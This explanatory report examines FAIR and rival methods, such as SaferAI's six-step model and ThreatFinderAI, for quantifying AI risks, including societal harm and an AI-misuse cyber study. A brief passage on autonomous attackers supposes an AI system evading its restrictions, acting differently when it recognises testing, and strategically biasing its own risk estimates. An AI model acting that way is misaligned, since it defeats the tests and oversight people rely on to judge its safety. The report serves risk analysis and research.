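With agents, it may not even be clear that anything has gone wrong. In *Taming Agentic AI risks with FAIR-CAM*, Wan applies the Institute's model of how controls work to AI agents and concedes that there is "no hard-and-fast rule" for when an agent's decision counts as a deviation. Wan considers overall results, such as whether the company has suffered a major financial loss, more reliable than somebody's disagreement with the decision, which isn't enough on its own. Looking at results would be little help to an analyst trying to forecast the loss.

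### Scarce data and wide ranges

Security teams can look up software flaws in public databases, but Huwyler objects that these databases don't track how often models hallucinate or discriminate, which makes frequencies difficult to estimate. Collections of AI incidents only partly fill this gap. Huwyler sorted 133 incidents reported between late May and mid-November 2025 into nine categories. Misuse accounted for 81 and unreliable outputs for 36, while bias, drift and four other categories together accounted for nine. Huwyler suspects that companies don't disclose bias and drift, but elsewhere calls bias one of the most prevalent failures, which contradicts these counts. Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't give a rate, because nobody knows how many AI systems were running without incident.

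FAIR's defenders reply that an analyst with little data should use a wide range. Elastic says that with no concrete data the range can run from 0 to 100 per cent, often with 50 per cent as the most likely value, and recommends narrowing it with whatever the analyst does know, such as how sensitive the data is. A wide range is more honest than a precise guess, but it can inflate the estimate when the event is rare. If the company in Lebo's playbook knew nothing about the chance of a leak and entered 0 to 100 per cent, the average would be 50 per cent, and the expected loss would rise tenfold, from $250,000 to $2.5 million. The analyst would do better to start from something known, such as how often staff leak files by email, and widen the range around that.

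AI errors are in one respect easier to study than attacks, because a company can put a few thousand typical questions to its chatbot and count the wrong answers, but it can't sample attackers in the same way. However, MIT CISR, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warns that the same input can produce different outputs and that suppliers update their models, sometimes without adequate notice. One executive told the centre that a model provider forbids its employees to show customers slides more than 48 hours old, so a measured error rate may also go out of date within days.

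### Estimating without the tree

An analyst can also simulate AI losses without FAIR's lower factors. In *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) built and tested ThreatFinderAI, a tool that takes a diagram of an AI system and suggests threats and countermeasures from published catalogues. Experts then estimate how many times each loss will happen and how much it will cost. The software simulates the number of events with a Poisson distribution and the costs with a log-normal one.

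Researchers tried FAIR with a law firm that was considering using a language model to draft objection letters. The firm could have the software remove clients' personal details from prompts and have staff review the letters, but either safeguard could fail. Experts estimated ranges, in Swiss francs, for three kinds of loss over ten years, with 90 or 95 per cent confidence. The "pessimistic" result is the 80th percentile of the simulated losses.

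| Loss | Events in ten years | Cost per event | Highest count × highest cost | "Pessimistic" result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection fine | 0–2 | 10,000–100,000 | 200,000 | 233,629 |
| Lost customers | 0–5 | 100,000–500,000 | 2,500,000 | 2,667,088 |
| Copyright dispute | 0–1 | 200,000–300,000 | 300,000 | 582,141 |

These results don't fit the inputs. Given the experts' confidence, losses should exceed the highest count times the highest cost in at most about one simulation in ten, but in all three rows they exceed it in more than one in five. The paper also calls the results annualised, although the inputs cover ten years. If the results are yearly figures, the mismatch is far worse.

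The difference from FAIR matters mainly when the firm compares controls. With FAIR's tree, the firm could estimate separately how often clients' details would enter a prompt and how often the software would fail to remove them, and then work out the value of a better filter. With ThreatFinderAI, the experts would have to guess the overall frequency again. Neither approach makes up for missing data, and von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove their estimates correct because data on AI risks is lacking. Their user test, with seven participants, checked whether people could find the relevant threats and use the tool, but did not check the accuracy of the loss figures.

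### Who promotes FAIR-AIR, and has anyone checked it?

Safe Security has a direct commercial interest in FAIR-AIR because it sells a platform that automates the five steps. It is also the FAIR Institute's technical adviser. Lebo is a director at Safe Security and heads the Institute's AI Workgroup, according to the FAIR Institute's *Managing the Lethal Trifecta of Third-Party & Agentic AI Risk*. Gallaher (2025), *From Subjective to Defensible*, is a white paper that urges people who govern AI to adopt methods such as FAIR. Safe Security's page for the paper describes FAIR as "the model that powers the SAFE platform".

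Other companies are involved too. The FAIR Institute's *Working Groups* page lists several Databricks employees in the AI group, and the Institute's post on agents recommends controls from Databricks' security framework. Ostrich Cyber-Risk, another risk company, sponsored a webinar on using the playbook, the FAIR Institute's *Assessing & Quantifying Enterprise GenAI Risk*.

No published study appears to have compared FAIR-AIR's forecasts with the losses that followed. Peters and Eian's test of incident forecasts comes closest, but it didn't cover AI failures or the size of losses.

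## Can FAIR measure the harm that advanced AI could do to society?

An Open FAIR analysis leaves out most harm to society because it counts only the loss to the primary stakeholder. The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA)* excludes "the impact to Secondary Stakeholders", so outsiders' losses count only when they lead to a cost for the primary stakeholder, such as a fine or a lawsuit, as with the insurer's customers.

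### A small loss for the developer, a large one for everyone else

Suppose criminals use a developer's AI model to carry out 200 extra ransomware attacks a year, in which they lock a company's files and demand payment. Each attack costs the victim $500,000, so society loses $100 million a year. Investigators trace only four of the 200 attacks to the model. The developer spends $50,000 responding to each of the four, and one leads to a lawsuit that costs it another $2 million, so the developer itself loses $2.2 million a year.

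Now suppose a safeguard costing $10 million a year would prevent half of the attacks. It would save society $50 million but the developer only $1.1 million, so an analyst who counted only the developer's loss would advise against it. If keeping fewer logs made the attacks half as easy to trace, the developer could save the same $1.1 million without preventing any of them. The Open Group notes that outsiders can't inflict losses on an organisation until they connect the event to it. With AI, that connection is often missing. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's contribution to an attack, even when other sources confirm it.

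The developer's loss also has a ceiling. A company worth $50 billion can't pay $1 trillion in damages, so the other $950 billion isn't part of its loss.

Analysts may exclude very unlikely disasters even earlier, because The Open Group advises them to avoid "speculative, highly improbable" scenarios. This advice is sensible for a company with a limited budget for analysis, but a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a $10 trillion catastrophe is an expected loss to society of $1 billion a year.

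### Could society be the stakeholder?

A defender of FAIR could reply that an analyst can name society as the stakeholder and count deaths instead of dollars. The Open Group says its standards apply to "any risk scenario" and reports that statistical consultants have used the approach for problems such as introducing a non-native species into an ecosystem.

The FAIR Institute's standard doesn't require users to put a price on each death, but Open FAIR would. Lawmakers don't always want deaths and financial damage combined. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes California's law on frontier AI as defining catastrophic risk by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

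A government accountable for a power grid fits the role of primary stakeholder, but society as a whole fits it only loosely. Naming society as the stakeholder would also require changing the checklist of losses. In the ransomware example, the victims' $100 million would become the primary loss. Any compensation they won from the developer would move money from one part of society to another, so the analyst would leave it out and count only the legal costs. Fines are also transfers, and when customers switch to a rival, the rival gains much of what the first company loses.

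Three of FAIR's six forms of loss (fines and judgments, competitive advantage, and reputation) would therefore largely cancel out. The analyst would have to add other forms, such as injury or the loss of public trust in elections. FAIR's multiplication would still work, but much of its practical guidance on loss would not. Neither standard requires a developer to take society's point of view.

### Three objections to FAIR

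*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) calls FAIR the most mature earlier attempt to bring actuarial-style quantification to cyber risk. But it argues that FAIR was designed for human attackers with fairly stable characteristics, can't keep up with fast-growing capabilities, and doesn't trace how a particular AI capability leads to harm.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop with 22 experts, but these objections come from two sentences in its literature review that cover FAIR and four other security frameworks together. One of the four is MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics that the paper elsewhere recommends as a starting point for shared risk models. Several of the paper's authors work at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that has developed an alternative method. The objections are worth checking against the standards.

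**Human attackers.** FAIR allows software to be a threat agent, so it can include an AI system that attacks by itself. But the system's probability of action is hard to estimate. The Open Group treats this probability as the result of the attacker's cost-benefit analysis. For example, thieves who notice new cameras around a cash machine will try to rob it less often.

A criminal who directs an AI agent still weighs the effort and risk against the reward, though the agent may greatly reduce the effort. Prosecution may not deter an AI system acting on its own, and The Open Group concedes that deterrents may not work on non-human threat agents. An analyst could instead count how often the system tries to evade its restrictions in 10,000 test tasks. However, workshop participants raised the concern that an AI system might behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested. FAIR can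 therefore include an autonomous AI attacker but offers little help in predicting when it will act.

**Growing capabilities.** FAIR's percentile scale ranks attackers against one another, so it doesn't show an improvement that they all share. Suppose a control has a resistance strength of 80, meaning that it stops 80 per cent of attackers. Then the attackers all get better AI models, and the control stops only 60 per cent. The average attacker is still at the 50th percentile, so the analyst has to lower the control's rating to 60, although the control itself hasn't changed. Susceptibility to a randomly chosen attacker doubles from 20 to 40 per cent. An analyst who keeps last year's ratings will miss this increase, and a company with hundreds of controls would have to re-rate them all after each major advance.

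The analyst could instead measure everyone against the attackers of a fixed year, such as 2024. Ratings of controls would then stay the same while threat capability rose. But the scale stops at 100, so it couldn't distinguish an attacker slightly better than anyone in 2024 from one vastly better.

Estimating susceptibility directly avoids the scale, but the estimate still goes out of date. Other methods share this problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that most current AI risk models are snapshots, and workshop participants generally agreed that analysts should update them when the evidence changes, such as when a much more capable model comes out. FAIR users could do the same.

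The strongest objection is that FAIR doesn't show how to get from an AI model's capabilities to the harm it could do. If a new model solves twice as many hacking exercises as the old one, FAIR's tree has no obvious place to enter that fact. The improvement might raise threat capability, raise contact frequency by bringing in new attackers, or increase the damage per attack. The Open Group says that the layers of the tree could in theory continue indefinitely, so an analyst may add a factor for AI skill beneath the existing ones, but the standard has no procedure for estimating that factor's effect.

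### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI's method is mainly an attempt to make that connection. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Analysts choose scenarios that each combine a type of attacker, target and attack. For cyberattacks, the categories they use give 560 combinations, which they narrow down using historical data and plausibility.
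2. They break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the steps an attack requires and the damage if it succeeds.
3. They estimate these values for a world in which attackers get little or no help from AI. This is the baseline.
4. They select indicators of what an AI model can do, usually its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Experts estimate how each value would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
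6. A Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates in a Bayesian network.

In the fifth step, experts might consider a model that can do coding tasks up to a particular difficulty and estimate the probability that a crime group using it would complete one stage of an attack. They answer separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their answers. Each gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence that the true value lies between those two. Once they have done this for about five levels of difficulty, analysts can enter a new model's score without consulting the experts again.

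Like FAIR, the method multiplies frequency, probability and harm, a common practice in risk management. Its four factors correspond closely to FAIR's, but Murray and colleagues don't present it as a version of FAIR. They cite the FAIR Institute only to support the point that cyber risk is well suited to quantification.

| SaferAI's factor | Nearest FAIR factor | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Part of threat event frequency | SaferAI estimates it separately, since AI may attract newcomers |
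| Attempts per attacker per year | The rest of threat event frequency | AI may let each attacker work faster |
| Probability that an attack succeeds | Susceptibility | Experts estimate each step of the attack, without percentiles |
| Damage per successful attack | Loss magnitude | SaferAI counts harm to victims worldwide |

The separate factors matter because modest increases in each multiply together. Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeed and each success costs $200,000. The baseline loss is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups by 20 per cent, attempts per group by 50 per cent, the success rate from 5 to 8 per cent and the damage per success by 10 per cent, the total more than triples to about $32 million, although no single factor has doubled.

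An analyst using FAIR could also compare a world with AI to one without it by running the analysis twice, as analysts already do to compare controls. The important addition is the link from benchmark scores to the factors. Experts make this link by judgement, and one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field in question.

Murray and colleagues checked their review of the baseline by secretly falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and spotting a wrong number about past attacks is easier than predicting what a better AI model will do. The method also shares some of FAIR's weaknesses in handling extreme losses and factors that affect each other. For instance, it doesn't link the number of attackers to their chance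 of success, even though easier attacks would probably attract more attackers.

### What the cyber study found

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. These experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which required about 50 estimates from each of them in each of two rounds.

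For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to give estimates as five different cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked the estimates for implausible values. They also ran the simulated experts on the small-business scenario to compare their estimates with the human panel's.

The AI's probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, and never more than 15 per cent away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by as much as 70 per cent. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, so an estimator that was 70 per cent lower on all three quantities would produce a total 97 per cent lower. In the study, the increase in total risk estimated by the human experts could be more than ten times the AI's estimate.

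The human experts didn't agree closely with each other either, especially about quantities. One, apparently overlooking the baseline, gave a value a third as large, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The comparison therefore shows that the AI estimators were more cautious than this panel, but not which group was more accurate.

In seven of the nine scenarios, attackers with the best AI of October 2025 caused more expected harm than in the baseline. A hypothetical model that could reliably solve all the benchmark tasks increased expected harm further. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios, and AI didn't consistently help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, or the reverse.

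Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The AI estimators argued that the AI tools of the time would mislead attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause: the AI estimators often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetrical one. For example, a baseline damage range of zero to $20 million, with $1 million most likely, has a PERT average of $4 million. If an estimator raises the most likely value by half, to $1.5 million, but narrows the range to between $0.5 million and $3 million, the average falls by 60 per cent, to about $1.6 million.

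The largest increase, in amateur phishing, is also doubtful. Phishing depends on social engineering, or manipulating people, but both benchmarks in the study test technical hacking skills. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a benchmark for social engineering, so the estimators had to infer how well a model writes deceptive emails from how well it solves security puzzles.

The study assumes that attackers have full access to the AI model's dangerous capabilities and that defenders don't improve, both of which push the estimates up. The cautious AI estimators probably push them down. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, though they think the results can help rank risks. Newer models have since overtaken those in the October 2025 results. Analysts can enter newer scores, but only until models solve every task in a benchmark. After that,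 the benchmark can't measure further improvement, just as a percentile scale can't go above 100.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that using AI to estimate the danger of AI could be circular, since the estimators are the same kind of system as the models under assessment. More capable estimators might also bias their answers strategically. But human experts are scarce, and the paper recommends research on combining their estimates with those of AI.

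Nine scenarios also don't add up to society's total cyber risk. Narrowing a scenario makes it easier to estimate, but it then covers less of the total risk. Workshop participants warned that many such risk models may in effect give lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that an AI model is safe enough to release.

### What the EU asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatories that provide the most advanced models to model and estimate systemic risks. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and experts have no consensus on what they are. This wording neither requires nor excludes FAIR. However, a developer that reported only its own expected fines and lost customers would say little about systemic risk.

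The Code's systemic risks are cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover all four, but they have tested it extensively only on cyberattacks, where past incidents provide a baseline. Biological attacks have been rare in recent years, which limits how high their baseline can plausibly be but leaves few cases to learn from. Loss of control has no baseline without AI, so the third step doesn't apply in the same way.

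They don't claim that the method works for more diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption to the job market. If AI gradually pushes down wages in an occupation, there are no attempted or successful attacks to count. The size of the harm depends on how employers, workers and governments respond over several years. FAIR has the same difficulty with a model's gradual drift.
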